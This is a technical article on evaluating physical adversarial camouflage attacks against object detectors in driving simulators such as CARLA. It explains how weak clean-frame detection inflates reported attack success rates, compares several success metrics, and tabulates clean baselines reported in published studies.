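# Detectors on simulated images: how weak clean performance distorts reported attack success

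## How an attack is tested in a driving simulator

A physical adversarial attack deliberately changes the appearance of a real object to make a computer-vision model misread it. The attacker might put a printed patch on a road sign or paint a pattern on a car. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, distinguishes this from a digital attack, in which the attacker edits the pixels of the image itself. Researchers often study attacks on self-driving cars, because a car that relies on cameras has to detect a parked vehicle before it can brake for it.

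Testing such an attack outdoors is slow because someone has to print the pattern, wrap a vehicle in it and photograph the vehicle from every side in sun, rain and fog. Researchers therefore do much of the testing in driving simulators, which generate street scenes by computer. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attack counts as having worked. The ASR is hard to interpret if the perception model under attack, known as the victim model, already has trouble with ordinary cars in simulated images. This problem is common because many victim models were trained only on photographs.

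### CARLA and the adversarial texture

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator that much of this research uses. CARLA is an open-source layer over Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. A server simulates and renders the town, and a Python program sends it instructions, such as to reset the scene, change the weather or place a camera with a given field of view. The 2017 release had two towns, 16 vehicle models and 18 combinations of lighting and weather; later releases added more towns. The most useful property for attack research is that CARLA provides the exact position and bounding box of every vehicle and pedestrian, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

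Adding an adversarial pattern to CARLA was difficult at first. Version 0.8.2 allowed no objects from outside its own library, so *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) had to change the simulator's source code. The paper put blank planes in the streets, and the simulator laid an image from a web server over each one at run time.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, built a tool that places a plain green patch in the scene and streams the adversarial texture onto it. CARLA then renders the patch with the same light, shadow and reflections as the rest of the scene. They compare this with the easier practice of pasting the texture onto the finished image, which leaves a patch on shaded pavement unshaded. Pasting also causes alignment errors. According to *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh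 and colleagues, 2026), a misalignment of a couple of pixels can drastically change the patch's appearance from one frame to the next, which leads evaluators to overestimate the attack.

The texture itself comes out of an optimisation that precedes the test. In the form that *R-PGA* (2026), a paper on camouflage for cars, gives for this whole family of methods, the attacker looks for the texture $T$ that solves

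$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,L\big(F(I(T,c)),\,y\big)\,\big]$$

Here $c$ is a viewing configuration (distance, angles, lighting), $I(T,c)$ is the image of the painted car under that configuration, $F$ is a detector, $y$ is the true answer and $L$ is a loss that falls as the detector does worse. In *R-PGA* the loss is the detector's confidence in the correct class, read from the predicted box that overlaps the true box most. The optimiser lowers this loss step by step, averaging over many configurations so that the pattern works from more than one angle. Unreal Engine cannot supply the gradients for this, so researchers optimise the pattern in a separate, differentiable renderer and return to the simulator for the test. The detector in the formula can differ from the one under test. *R-PGA* optimised its camouflage against YOLOv3, a widely used detector, and then tested it on five others.

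### One test, step by step

To test an attack on a parked car, for example, the researcher places the car in a CARLA town, fixes the weather and chooses a set of camera positions. The simulator renders one image from each position with the car in its ordinary paint, which gives the clean frames. The researcher then replaces the paint with the adversarial texture and renders the same views again, changing nothing else. The researcher runs the victim model on both sets, compares its output with the true boxes from the simulator, and counts the frames in which the model found the car. The model's performance on the clean frames is the clean baseline, which is fair only if the scene, viewpoint and weather match those of the attacked frames.

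The grid of views can be large. *R-PGA* uses six weather settings, four distances from 5 to 20 metres, ten camera pitch angles from level to straight down, and 18 directions around the car, 20 degrees apart, which makes 6 × 4 × 10 × 18 = 4,320 images for each camouflage method. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses distances from 5 to 40 metres, camera elevations up to 50 degrees, 36 directions around the car and four lighting conditions. It produces the camouflage at 60 locations and evaluates it at 20 others. Phute and colleagues replace fixed views with camera paths, including two orbits of the target and a flyover, each about 100 frames long.

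These choices affect the victim detector even without an attack. A car at 40 metres covers roughly one sixty-fourth of the pixels it covers at 5 metres, and a car seen from straight above shows a roof and a bonnet but no wheels. Two studies can therefore get quite different clean baselines with the same detector, car model and simulator.

### From detector output to hits and misses

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of detections. Each has a rectangular box, a class label such as "car" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Most detectors produce many low-scoring detections, so the user sets a score threshold and discards everything below it. With a threshold of 0.5, the output omits a car that the detector found with a score of 0.48.

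A detection also has to be in the right place. The standard test is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box and the true box share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and a predicted box of the same size is 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the shift is 40 pixels, they share 3,000 and cover 7,000, and the IoU drops to 0.43. A common rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match, so the detector has found the car in the first case and missed it in the second.

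A hit is a detection with the right class, a score at or above the threshold and enough overlap with the true box. If no detection of the car meets all three conditions, the frame is a miss. These criteria vary between studies. In their 2026 tests, Liu and colleagues call an attack successful when the confidence score falls below 50%. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) concerns systems that combine images from several cameras into a map of the road from above. For these systems, a match depends on the distance between the predicted and true centres of the car on the ground rather than on box overlap in the image.

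Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's output without settling on one score threshold. It combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. The calculation goes down the list of detections from the most to the least confident and tracks both quantities; AP is the area under the resulting curve,

$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

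with $p(r)$ the precision at recall $r$.

In a test set of four cars, for example, a detector might return correct boxes at confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, return a false alarm at 0.6, and miss the fourth car. Precision is 1 after the first and second cars are found, and 3/4 after the third, because one of the four boxes so far is wrong. Each car is worth a quarter of the recall, so AP = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.69. Counting the cars found at a confidence threshold of 0.5 gives two hits and two misses from the same output. The two results differ only because the correct box at 0.3 adds to AP but falls below the threshold.

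AP@0.5 is the average precision when a detection counts as a match at an IoU of 0.5 or more. When there are several object classes, mAP@50 is the mean of their AP@0.5 values. A lower value of either on attacked frames suggests a stronger attack, but only when compared with the value on clean frames.

### Three kinds of victim

A real-trained victim is a detector trained only on photographs. In *R-PGA*, a typical case, all six main detectors were trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes, and were used unchanged in the CARLA test. Such detectors appeal largely because anyone can download them and because earlier papers used the same ones, which allows comparison. Phute and colleagues give similar reasons for optimising their own texture against DETR, another real-trained detector, and they chose target objects from the COCO categories so that the detectors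 would at least have been trained on those classes. A better reason is that a model trained on real images seems the natural stand-in for testing what an attack would do to a camera on a real road, although its training included no rendered frames.

Researchers can fine-tune a detector that performs poorly on clean simulated images. A simulator-tuned victim is trained first on photographs and then briefly on rendered frames, which the simulator labels automatically. In *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), for example, researchers trained a pretrained YOLOv5x detector for another 500 iterations on car images from EG3D, a neural network that generates views of 3D objects. They used the tuned detector to draw boxes on more generated images rather than as an attack target, but a simulator-tuned victim is made the same way. The aim is for the victim to find clean objects in the simulator reliably,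 so that a miss under attack is better evidence that the attack worked. The drawback is that the tuned victim differs from the model people actually deploy or download.

A simulator-trained victim is a model that learned its driving or detection task from simulator data alone. Dosovitskiy and colleagues provided an early example when they introduced CARLA. They recorded about 14 hours of human driving in one of the simulator's two towns and trained a neural network to predict the driver's action from the camera image and a command such as "drive straight at the next intersection". Such models suit experiments that measure how an attack affects the vehicle's motion, because the victim in these experiments must be able to drive in the simulator.

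In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three open-source driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. They explain that they used these because shared models for other simulators are rare and building their own would have been costly. They scored each attack by lane infractions, route deviation and how much of the route the vehicle completed. The same route driven without the patch is the equivalent of a clean frame in such a test.

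### Why a rendered frame can defeat a competent detector

Domain shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is tested on. When a detector trained on real images is attacked in a simulator, the shift has two sources, which call for different remedies.

The same car in the same position looks different when a game engine draws it than when a camera photographs it. Paint reflects light in a simplified way, shadows are too clean, and the grain and blur of a real camera sensor may be absent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that they kept the geometry and textures in CARLA simple so that the simulator would run fast. *R-PGA* lists the gap between rendered and real images among the causes of weak camouflage, and adds that simulated configurations usually leave out variation in lighting or model it too simply. Phute and colleagues found that Unreal Engine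 on a Linux server without a display saves images without the brightness encoding that Windows applies automatically, so the same scene comes out darker on Linux unless someone corrects it.

The other source is content, meaning what is in the picture and where the camera is. A simulator has a limited stock of car models, and its streets repeat. Viewpoint probably matters more. People mostly photograph cars from about standing height, whereas the camera in an attack test may circle the car at a steep angle or look straight down on it. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) tested detectors on an unaltered car from 12 to 30 metres overhead, and they reached an AP of only 0.22 to 0.44. Its scenes were built with a technique called Gaussian splatting, not a driving simulator, and the test does not isolate viewpoint as the cause.

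A better renderer would reduce the shift in appearance but leave the overhead view just as unfamiliar. A real drone photograph has authentic light but an unusual angle. The distinction also applies to victim models trained in a simulator. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their agents in one town under four weather conditions and also tested them in a second town and under two new weather conditions, so a model can face domain shift even within the simulator.

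### Forty successes without an attack

If a detector finds the car in only 60 of 100 clean frames, it will also miss 40 cars when the same frames are rendered with a texture that has no effect. A researcher who never checks the clean frames would then report an attack success rate of 40%. If the texture instead hides 12 of the 60 cars that the detector found in the clean frames, the reported success rate rises to 52%, although the texture caused only 12 of the 52 misses. With a detector that finds the car in 98 of the 100 clean frames, the reported success rate for the texture with no effect would be 2%.

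The arithmetic assumes that no texture makes a car easier to find. Some textures can, so 40 is not a strict minimum. Still, every attack looks more successful when the victim is worse at detecting ordinary cars in rendered frames. Researchers use several competing formulas to account for this. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* bases the success rate of its real-world test only on vehicles that the victim detected in clean paint. Phute and colleagues checked 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and optimiser, and excluded from the score the 14 in which the detector missed the object with no attack present.

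## How attack success is calculated when clean detections are missing

The simulator renders each view with and without the attack texture, so a researcher can tell which of the detector's misses would have happened anyway. This is very hard to do outdoors, where the light changes between photographs. But researchers usually reduce the paired frames to a single percentage, which depends on which frames they count and what they divide by.

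### Four outcomes for each pair of frames

For each view in the test, the victim detector either finds or misses the clean car, and either finds or misses the attacked car. Counting the views with each combination of results gives four numbers.

| | Finds the attacked car | Misses the attacked car |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the clean car | $a$ | $b$ (flips) |
| Misses the clean car | $c$ (rescues) | $d$ |

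A flip is a car that the victim detected in ordinary paint but missed under the texture. Flips are the only misses that the texture could have caused. A rescue is a car that the victim missed in ordinary paint but detected under the texture, which might happen when a bright pattern makes a dark car stand out from a dark road. In the $d$ pairs, the victim missed the car both times, so the texture had no detection to remove.

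Let $N = a+b+c+d$ be the number of views. The clean detection rate is $p = (a+b)/N$ and the attacked detection rate is $q = (a+c)/N$. Four measures of attack success follow:

$$\text{unconditional miss rate} = \frac{b+d}{N} = 1-q$$

$$\text{conditional ASR} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

$$\text{percentage-point drop} = \frac{b-c}{N} = p-q$$

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{b-c}{a+b} = 1-\frac{q}{p}$$

The unconditional miss rate does not use the clean frames. Conditional ASR is the share of cars detected in ordinary paint that the victim detector misses under attack. The percentage-point drop is the net number of detections lost per 100 views, and the relative drop is that loss as a share of the clean detections.

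Conditional ASR and relative drop have the same denominator and differ by $c/(a+b)$. This difference comes only from rescues, so the two are equal if the texture never makes the detector find a car it missed in the clean image.

Entomologists have long had a similar problem. Some insects in a trial die without any insecticide, so the death count in the sprayed group overstates the effect of the spray. The standard remedy, which W. S. Abbott published in 1925, compares survivors with survivors:

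$$\text{corrected mortality} = 1-\frac{\text{survival rate with insecticide}}{\text{survival rate without it}}$$

If 60 of 100 unsprayed insects survive and 41 of 100 sprayed ones do, the corrected mortality is (60 − 41)/60, or 31.7%, although 59 sprayed insects died. Relative drop is calculated the same way, with detection in place of survival and the clean frames in place of the unsprayed group. The analogy is imperfect in two ways. A simulator can render the same view with and without the attack texture, but an entomologist cannot observe the same insect both sprayed and unsprayed. Also, while insecticide cannot revive a dead insect, an attack texture can make the detector find a car it missed in the clean frame.

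### A strong victim and a weak one

Suppose a researcher tests one texture on two victim detectors, A and B, using the same 100 views of a car. Detector A detects the clean car in 95 views, and the texture makes it miss the car in 38 of those. Detector B detects the clean car in only 60 views. The texture makes it miss the car in 24 of those, but also makes it detect the car in 5 of the 40 views where it missed the clean one.

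| | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cars found | 95 | 60 |
| Flips | 38 | 24 |
| Rescues | 0 | 5 |
| Attacked cars found | 57 | 41 |
| Unconditional miss rate | 43% | 59% |
| Conditional ASR | 40% | 40% |
| Percentage-point drop | 38 points | 19 points |
| Relative drop | 40% | 31.7% |

The texture appears much more effective against victim B than against victim A when measured by unconditional miss rate, but only half as effective when measured by percentage-point drop. Conditional ASR is the same for both because the texture hid two in five of the cars that each victim could detect without it.

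To see why the measures move in opposite directions, write $s$ for the conditional ASR and $r$ for the share of missed clean cars that the texture rescues. Then

$$\text{unconditional miss rate} = ps + (1-p)(1-r)$$

$$\text{percentage-point drop} = ps - (1-p)r$$

A weaker victim has a smaller $p$, which shrinks the first term in both formulas because there are fewer detections to remove. In the miss rate, the second term grows by more than the first shrinks unless rescues are very common, because nearly every car the victim missed in ordinary paint counts as a success. With $s$ at 40% and no rescues, each 10-point fall in the clean detection rate raises the miss rate by 6 points and lowers the drop by 4.

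Clean misses also distort the scores of weak attacks more than those of strong ones. Without rescues, the unconditional miss rate exceeds the conditional ASR by $(1-p)(1-s)$. If a victim detector finds 60% of clean cars, a texture that makes it miss 40% of those cars has an unconditional miss rate of 64%, and one that makes it miss 90% has a rate of 94%. The victim's clean misses add 24 points to the weaker texture's score and 4 to the stronger one's, which narrows the gap between them from 50 points to 30.

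Relative drop only partly avoids this problem. If victim B's clean detection rate fell to 20% while its flip rate stayed at 40% and its rescue rate at 5 in 40, the texture would flip 8 of 100 views and rescue 10. The relative drop would be minus 10%, a sign that normally indicates the texture helps the victim, even though it would still hide two in five of the cars the victim detects without it.

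### How a harmless texture would score

A good measure of attack success should be close to zero for a texture that has no systematic effect on detection. Even an ordinary change of colour will turn some detections into misses, because one car's score may drop from 0.51 to 0.49 and fall below the threshold. Another car will cross the threshold in the other direction. Suppose a plain repaint turns 5 of victim B's 60 detections into misses and 5 of its 40 misses into detections. The unconditional miss rate is then 40% and the conditional ASR is 8.3%, while the percentage-point drop and the relative drop are both zero.

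The best argument for relative drop is that conditional ASR tends to be above zero even for a harmless texture. Random changes near the detection threshold cause some detected objects to be missed and some missed objects to be detected, but conditional ASR counts only the new misses. This inflates it more when many clean detections are marginal.

Relative drop can also hide a real effect, because rescues cancel out flips. A texture might flip 24 of victim B's detections from the front and rescue 20 cars seen from behind. The relative drop is then (24 − 20)/60, or 6.7%, even though the rescues from behind don't help a driver approaching from the front. Judging how dangerous the texture is requires the number of flips, while judging whether it does more than ordinary paint requires the number of rescues as well.

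Another weakness of conditional ASR is that it scores each victim on a different set of views, since it counts only those in which that victim detects the clean car. Victim A is scored on 95 views and victim B on 60, probably the 60 in which the car is near, large and well lit. Their equal scores of 40% therefore don't necessarily mean that the two detectors are equally robust. To compare detectors, researchers can count only the views in which every victim detects the clean car, but this sample is smaller and easier.

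### What two published rates reveal

A paper that gives only the clean and attacked detection rates fixes the relative drop exactly, but it leaves the number of flips open. The flips must make up at least $p-q$ of all views, since rescues cannot be negative. They also cannot outnumber the clean detections or the attacked misses. Dividing by $p$ gives the range in which the conditional ASR must lie:

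$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p-q}{p}\right)\ \le\ s\ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-q}{p}\right)$$

The range runs from 40% to 45.3% for victim A and from 31.7% to 98.3% for victim B. For counting flips, the two published numbers are therefore nearly as good as the full table when the clean baseline is high, but almost useless when it is low.

### What published studies divide by

*FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a camouflage that covers a car's whole painted surface, optimised it against YOLOv3 and tested it on four other detectors. The paper defines ASR as the percentage of target vehicles that the detector found before the attack and either missed or detected falsely afterwards. This most naturally means conditional ASR, $b/(a+b)$, although the wording does not quite rule out dividing by all vehicles. Counting false detections as successes matters because the detectors sometimes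 still drew a box around a painted car but labelled it as another category.

In *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of physical attacks in CARLA, the formula is

$$\text{ASR} = 1-\frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $M$ is whichever performance metric the researcher has chosen. This is relative drop under the name of attack success rate. If $M$ is recall at a fixed threshold, with one target car per frame, the formula is exactly $1-q/p$. If $M$ is average precision, false alarms enter as well.

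In the four-car example from the previous section, the detector had correct boxes at confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and a false alarm at 0.6, for an AP of 0.69. A second false alarm at 0.7 lowers the precision at the third car from 3/4 to 3/5 and the AP to 0.65. The "success rate" is then about 5%, although the detector still finds the same three cars.

The ASR in Liu and colleagues' 2026 multi-model camouflage tests comes closest to the unconditional miss rate. They define it as the proportion of samples in which the detector's confidence in the camouflaged target falls below 50%. They do not mention excluding samples in which confidence was already below 50% with ordinary paint, so the denominator appears to be all samples.

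The choice among the unconditional miss rate, the percentage-point drop and the relative drop hardly matters for the papers' main claim that one camouflage beats another on a given detector. When several textures are tested on the same detector in the same views, the clean detection rate $p$ is fixed, so all three formulas rank the textures in the same order.

Comparisons between victim detectors are less reliable, because the ranking can depend on whether the loss is measured in AP points or as a share of clean AP. Liu and colleagues give clean values for three detectors, and two of them switch order in this way. One camouflage, optimised against Swin-T and YOLOv3, reduced the AP of a detector labelled Dino-C from 80.67 to 16.56 and that of Cascade R-CNN from 89.77 to 21.84. Cascade R-CNN lost more points (67.9 against 64.1), but Dino-C lost a larger share of its clean AP (79.5% against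 75.7%).

The same caution applies to comparing simulated results with physical ones. Liu and colleagues report ASRs of about 77% to 82% for three groups of detectors in CARLA, and about 66% to 73% in photographs of a camouflaged 1:18 scale model. They attribute the decline mainly to differences between the simulated and physical scenes. Part of the decline could come from the ASR formula, if the detectors find clean cars more reliably in photographs.

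A rough calculation suggests that the formula explains a small part of the gap. The three clean AP values average 88. If 88% were also the clean detection rate, a texture that hid 70% of the cars detected when clean would have an unconditional miss rate of about 74%. With a detector that never missed a clean car, the rate would be 70%. The formula would then account for about 4 points of the 9-to-11-point gap.

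Research on image classifiers offers a way to avoid the ambiguity. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) applied each of ten adversarial patches to 5,000 test images and ran 127 classifiers on the results. It separately reports accuracy without a patch, accuracy with one, and the share of patched images assigned to the attacker's chosen class. Classifiers seldom choose that class through ordinary error, so a weak classifier's mistakes add little to the last number.

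When a patch was present, classifiers trained to resist attacks lost about as much accuracy as standard ones, but they almost never gave the attacker's answer. Measuring these two effects separately does not help with camouflage meant to make a car disappear, because a failed detection looks the same whether the camouflage caused it or the detector would have missed the car anyway.

### Two meanings of P@0.5

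Many camouflage papers also report a figure called P@0.5, where 0.5 can refer to either of two thresholds. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019), which put patterns on the clothing of rendered human figures, uses 0.5 as a score threshold. It deliberately leaves out IoU because it aims to measure whether the detector hits or misses the true label. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), a paper on car camouflage, P@0.5 reflects both IoU and precision, following an earlier attack called CAMOU. Wang and colleagues similarly define P@0.5 as the percentage of correct detections at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

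A detector can label a box "car" with confidence 0.9 even though the box has an IoU of only 0.43 with the true one. That box counts as a hit under the score threshold but a miss under the IoU threshold. Some attacks aim for this result. Wang and colleagues include the overlap between the predicted box and the true one among the terms they minimise. When they used that term without the other attack terms, the camouflage reached an ASR of 90.96% on YOLOv5, compared with 46.16% for the term that lowers the detector's confidence that a box contains any object.

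*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* calculates P@0.5 by counting the cases in which the detector is right about both the original figure and the camouflaged one, then dividing by the total number of images. In the notation used here, that is $a/N$. For unaltered figures the two images are the same, so P@0.5 equals $p$, and the reported drop is $p - a/N = b/N$. This is the share of all views in which camouflage turned a right answer into a wrong one, with no deduction for rescues, where it did the reverse.

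The choice makes little difference in that study because the clean baseline was high. For standing figures, one Faster R-CNN detector scored 0.98 on the originals and 0.07 on those with the most extensive camouflage, with 1,080 images per pattern. The drop is 91 points, the conditional ASR is 93%, and rescues can make up at most 2% of the views.

The figures that Wang and colleagues give for YOLOv5 are harder to reconcile. P@0.5 falls from 92.07% to 32.07%, a relative drop of 65.2%, but the ASR for the same detector and camouflage is 87.67%. Suppose that P@0.5 is a detection rate and that both figures come from the same frames. Out of 100 views, the detector would find 92.07 cars without the camouflage and lose 87.67% of them under attack, leaving 11.35. To reach 32.07 detections under attack, it would also have to find 20.72 cars that it had missed without the camouflage, but it had missed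 only 7.93. Under these assumptions, the highest conditional ASR compatible with the two P@0.5 values is 73.8%.

At least one of the two assumptions must therefore be wrong. P@0.5 may be a precision, calculated by dividing by the number of reported boxes, or the two figures may be based on different images or different rules for counting a hit. The clean value may also come from a different source, since Wang and colleagues took comparison results from *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, explaining that the test set and detectors were identical. Whatever the cause, readers cannot use the P@0.5 values to calculate how many flips were counted in the ASR.

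### ALLUDE and the assumption of perfect clean detection

In their 2026 paper on ALLUDE, a system that joins Unreal Engine to a differentiable renderer, Phute and colleagues describe attack success rate (ASR) as the fraction of frames in which the detector no longer finds the target. They object that this assumes perfect detection without an attack. Their objection applies to the unconditional miss rate but not to conditional ASR, which excludes frames where the detector misses the target even without an attack.

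Phute and colleagues' evidence comes from 100 of the 5,400 possible test configurations in ALLUDE, or 1.85%. Each configuration combines one of four optimisers, one of ten objects in its own scene, one of five camera paths, one of nine weather and lighting conditions, and one of three detectors. They chose the 100 by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over every factor, so each object, for example, appears in ten configurations. This sample is good for estimating the effect of one factor at a time but too small to show how factors combine, as they acknowledge.

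Phute and colleagues left out of the score 14 configurations with a clean mAP@50 of zero, which the paper calls indeterminate. They counted an attack as successful if the attacked mAP@50 was below 0.5, which happened in 40 of the remaining 86 configurations (46.5%). The attack lowered mAP@50 by at least 0.10 in 62 of the 86. Counting the indeterminate configurations as successes would have raised the success rate to 54%.

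The shift is 7.5 points overall but much larger for some objects. Six of the 14 exclusions were benches. The attack succeeded in two of the four remaining bench configurations, a rate of 50%. Counting the six undetected benches as successes would have raised the rate to 80%. No buses, fire hydrants, parking meters, pedestrians or stop signs were excluded, so the two methods of counting agree for those objects.

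Exclusion also changes what the results mean. Phute and colleagues fitted a regression to the 86 outcomes and found that the object and the camera path had significant effects, but weather did not. They attribute the failures in the indeterminate configurations to weather and camera path, so excluding those configurations removes cases in which bad weather alone may have hidden the object. The regression result applies only where clean detection still works, as they acknowledge. The exclusions also unbalance the sample, leaving ten buses but only four benches.

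### Testing the proposed remedy

Instead of ASR, Phute and colleagues report the target class's mAP@50 under attack, which they consider meaningful even when clean detection is imperfect. This metric also doesn't require choosing a score threshold, but it does not separate the attack's effect from the detector's own errors. If the clean mAP@50 is 0.89 and the texture has no effect, the mAP@50 under attack is also 0.89, and a reader who expects 1.00 from an unattacked detector will wrongly conclude that the attack was slightly successful.

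The difficulty is plain when the attacked value is written as a product:

$$M_{\text{attack}} = M_{\text{clean}}\times(1-\text{relative drop})$$

An attack that halves a clean mAP of 0.90 and one that cuts a clean mAP of 0.50 by a tenth both result in an mAP of 0.45. If any mAP below 0.5 counts as a success, both attacks count equally.

Pintor and colleagues found a similar dependence among image classifiers. When they applied random patches, not optimised to mislead a model, a classifier's accuracy with the patch was nearly a linear function of its accuracy without one. Accuracy with the patch, taken alone, therefore mostly reflected how good the classifier was.

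Phute and colleagues' second experiment shows the effect in a driving scene. They put several published camouflage textures on an Audi e-tron and recorded DETR's mAP@50 along different camera paths. In ordinary paint, the car scored 1.00 on a wide orbit, 0.94 on a tight orbit and 0.89 on the flyover. With the texture by Wang and colleagues, it scored 0.86 on the wide orbit and 0.82 on the flyover. The texture therefore lowered the score by 0.14 on the wide orbit and 0.07 on the flyover, making it twice as effective on the wide orbit. Without the clean scores, it would appear to work better on the flyover, where the attacked score was lower.

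ALLUDE's own texture has almost the same attacked score on the flyover and the tight orbit, 0.78 and 0.76, but the reductions from the clean score are 0.11 and 0.18. These reductions can be calculated because Phute and colleagues report clean scores alongside the attacked ones. However, they say they used the detector's clean detections in each frame as the ground truth. A frame with no clean detection would then have no true box to find, and it is unclear how such frames count toward the flyover's clean score of 0.89.

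In the sampled experiment, the success criterion uses the clean mAP@50 only to exclude configurations where it is exactly zero. A configuration with a clean mAP@50 of 0.3 would stay in the sample and count as a success regardless of the texture's effect. Judging by the published totals, this was probably uncommon. For traffic lights, buses, motorcycles, benches and cars, every scored configuration showed a reduction of at least 0.10. These five objects account for 27 of the 40 successes, so the attack had a measurable effect in those 27 cases, although the totals do not show how far below 1.00 the clean scores already were.

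Readers need both the attacked value and the clean value from the same scene, viewpoint and weather to calculate the drop in points and the relative drop, and to see how much of a low score was already there before the attack. The relative drop becomes unreliable when the clean value is small. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 is a relative drop of 50%, but a few frames could produce it by chance. When the clean value is zero, the relative drop and conditional ASR are both undefined, and the researcher can only exclude the condition and report how many were excluded.

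## How well detectors trained on photographs perform on rendered frames

Every measure of attack success depends on how often the detector finds the car when there is no attack. Readers cannot assume a value for this rate, because published clean scores in CARLA for YOLOv3 trained on real images range from 52.5% to 90.2%.

### Two directions of transfer

Most research on simulated driving images tests how well a model trained on rendered images works on real ones. Developers would like to train on rendered images because the simulator labels them for free. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) uses CARLA data to train detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes, then evaluates them on real recordings. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) does the same for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. Detectors trained only on CARLA's simulated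 events performed poorly on real ones, and performance improved almost linearly as the share of real training data rose.

In an attack test on a real-trained victim, the model has learned from photographs and is tested on rendered images. The performance gap for a detector trained on rendered images and tested on photographs is a poor guide to the gap in this direction. A detector trained in CARLA learns from a few dozen car models on repetitive streets, and it may come to rely on details that real cars lack. A detector trained on COCO has learned from tens of thousands of photographed cars in varied light, so a rendered car may be only one more unusual car.

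Measuring the effect of rendering directly requires the same scene both photographed and rendered. In 2016, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues built Virtual KITTI by recreating five driving videos in a game engine with the same camera path and traffic. The videos came from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car in Karlsruhe. Vehicle-tracking systems trained on real images behaved similarly on the original videos and the rendered copies. Performance sometimes dropped sharply when the researchers changed the weather or imaging conditions in the copies.

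This suggests that rendering alone need not severely impair a detector trained on photographs, at least when the camera looks along the road from a car. But the result is ten years old and concerns tracking vehicles through video, which is easier in some ways than finding one parked car from an arbitrary angle. *Synth It Like KITTI* uses the later version of the dataset, Virtual KITTI 2, for the opposite purpose, as a source of training data.

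The CARLA camouflage studies usually report results for the car in ordinary paint, in a row labelled "Normal", "Raw" or "ORI". These rows show how often detectors trained on photographs fail on clean rendered frames. Because the studies do not include matched photographs, the rows do not show how many of those failures come from the rendering itself.

### Clean scores in an early CARLA study

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) reports clean results for four detectors trained on COCO and four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 categories. The researchers put a car at 155 random points in CARLA, took 100 images at each, and kept 3,000 of the images for testing. The camera was 5 to 20 metres away, in one of eight directions, and pointed down at 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° or 90°, so no image shows the car from its own height.

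The first four rows below give P@0.5 and the last four give classification accuracy, both in percent. The camouflage is the paper's own.

| Victim | Ordinary paint | Camouflage | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 92.07 | 72.58 | 19.49 | 21.2% |
| SSD | 81.54 | 65.81 | 15.73 | 19.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.04 | 62.11 | 23.93 | 27.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.24 | 70.21 | 19.03 | 21.3% |
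| Inception-V3 | 74.36 | 39.86 | 34.50 | 46.4% |
| VGG-19 | 40.62 | 30.18 | 10.44 | 25.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 73.51 | 32.49 | 41.02 | 55.8% |
| DenseNet | 71.91 | 55.42 | 16.49 | 22.9% |

If P@0.5 is roughly a detection rate, a texture with no effect would have an unconditional miss rate of about 8% on YOLOv5 and 18% on SSD. The classifiers are much further from a perfect clean score. VGG-19 misclassifies 59% of the clean frames, so its error rate under attack would be 59% even if the texture had no effect.

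VGG-19 correctly classifies a little over 70% of ImageNet's own test photographs, only a few points below the other three classifiers, but in CARLA it trails them by more than 30 points. Its accuracy on photographs therefore did not predict that it would do so much worse than the others on the same rendered frames. Some of the errors may be mild, because ImageNet splits cars into several categories and a classifier can confuse a convertible with a sports car.

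VGG-19 also shows how a weak baseline can change a robustness ranking. It has the smallest percentage-point drop of the four classifiers, at 10.44 points, but DenseNet has a smaller relative drop, and VGG-19 has the lowest accuracy under attack. The percentage-point ranking is the most misleading of the three because VGG-19 has little accuracy to lose.

### The same detectors in later studies

Three newer camouflage papers and one benchmark tested COCO-trained detectors on clean cars in CARLA. *CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind text-to-image generators, to produce camouflage that looks more natural. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the optimisation consistent across distances and angles. The third paper is *R-PGA*, and the benchmark is PADetBench,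 by Lian and colleagues. The table gives AP@0.5 in percent for the clean car, or mAP50 for PADetBench.

| Detector | Lyu and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | *R-PGA* | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 52.5 | – |
| YOLOX | – | 95.3 | 74.0 | 90.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.1 | 95.7 | 57.1 | 77.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | – | 97.7 | 62.7 | – |
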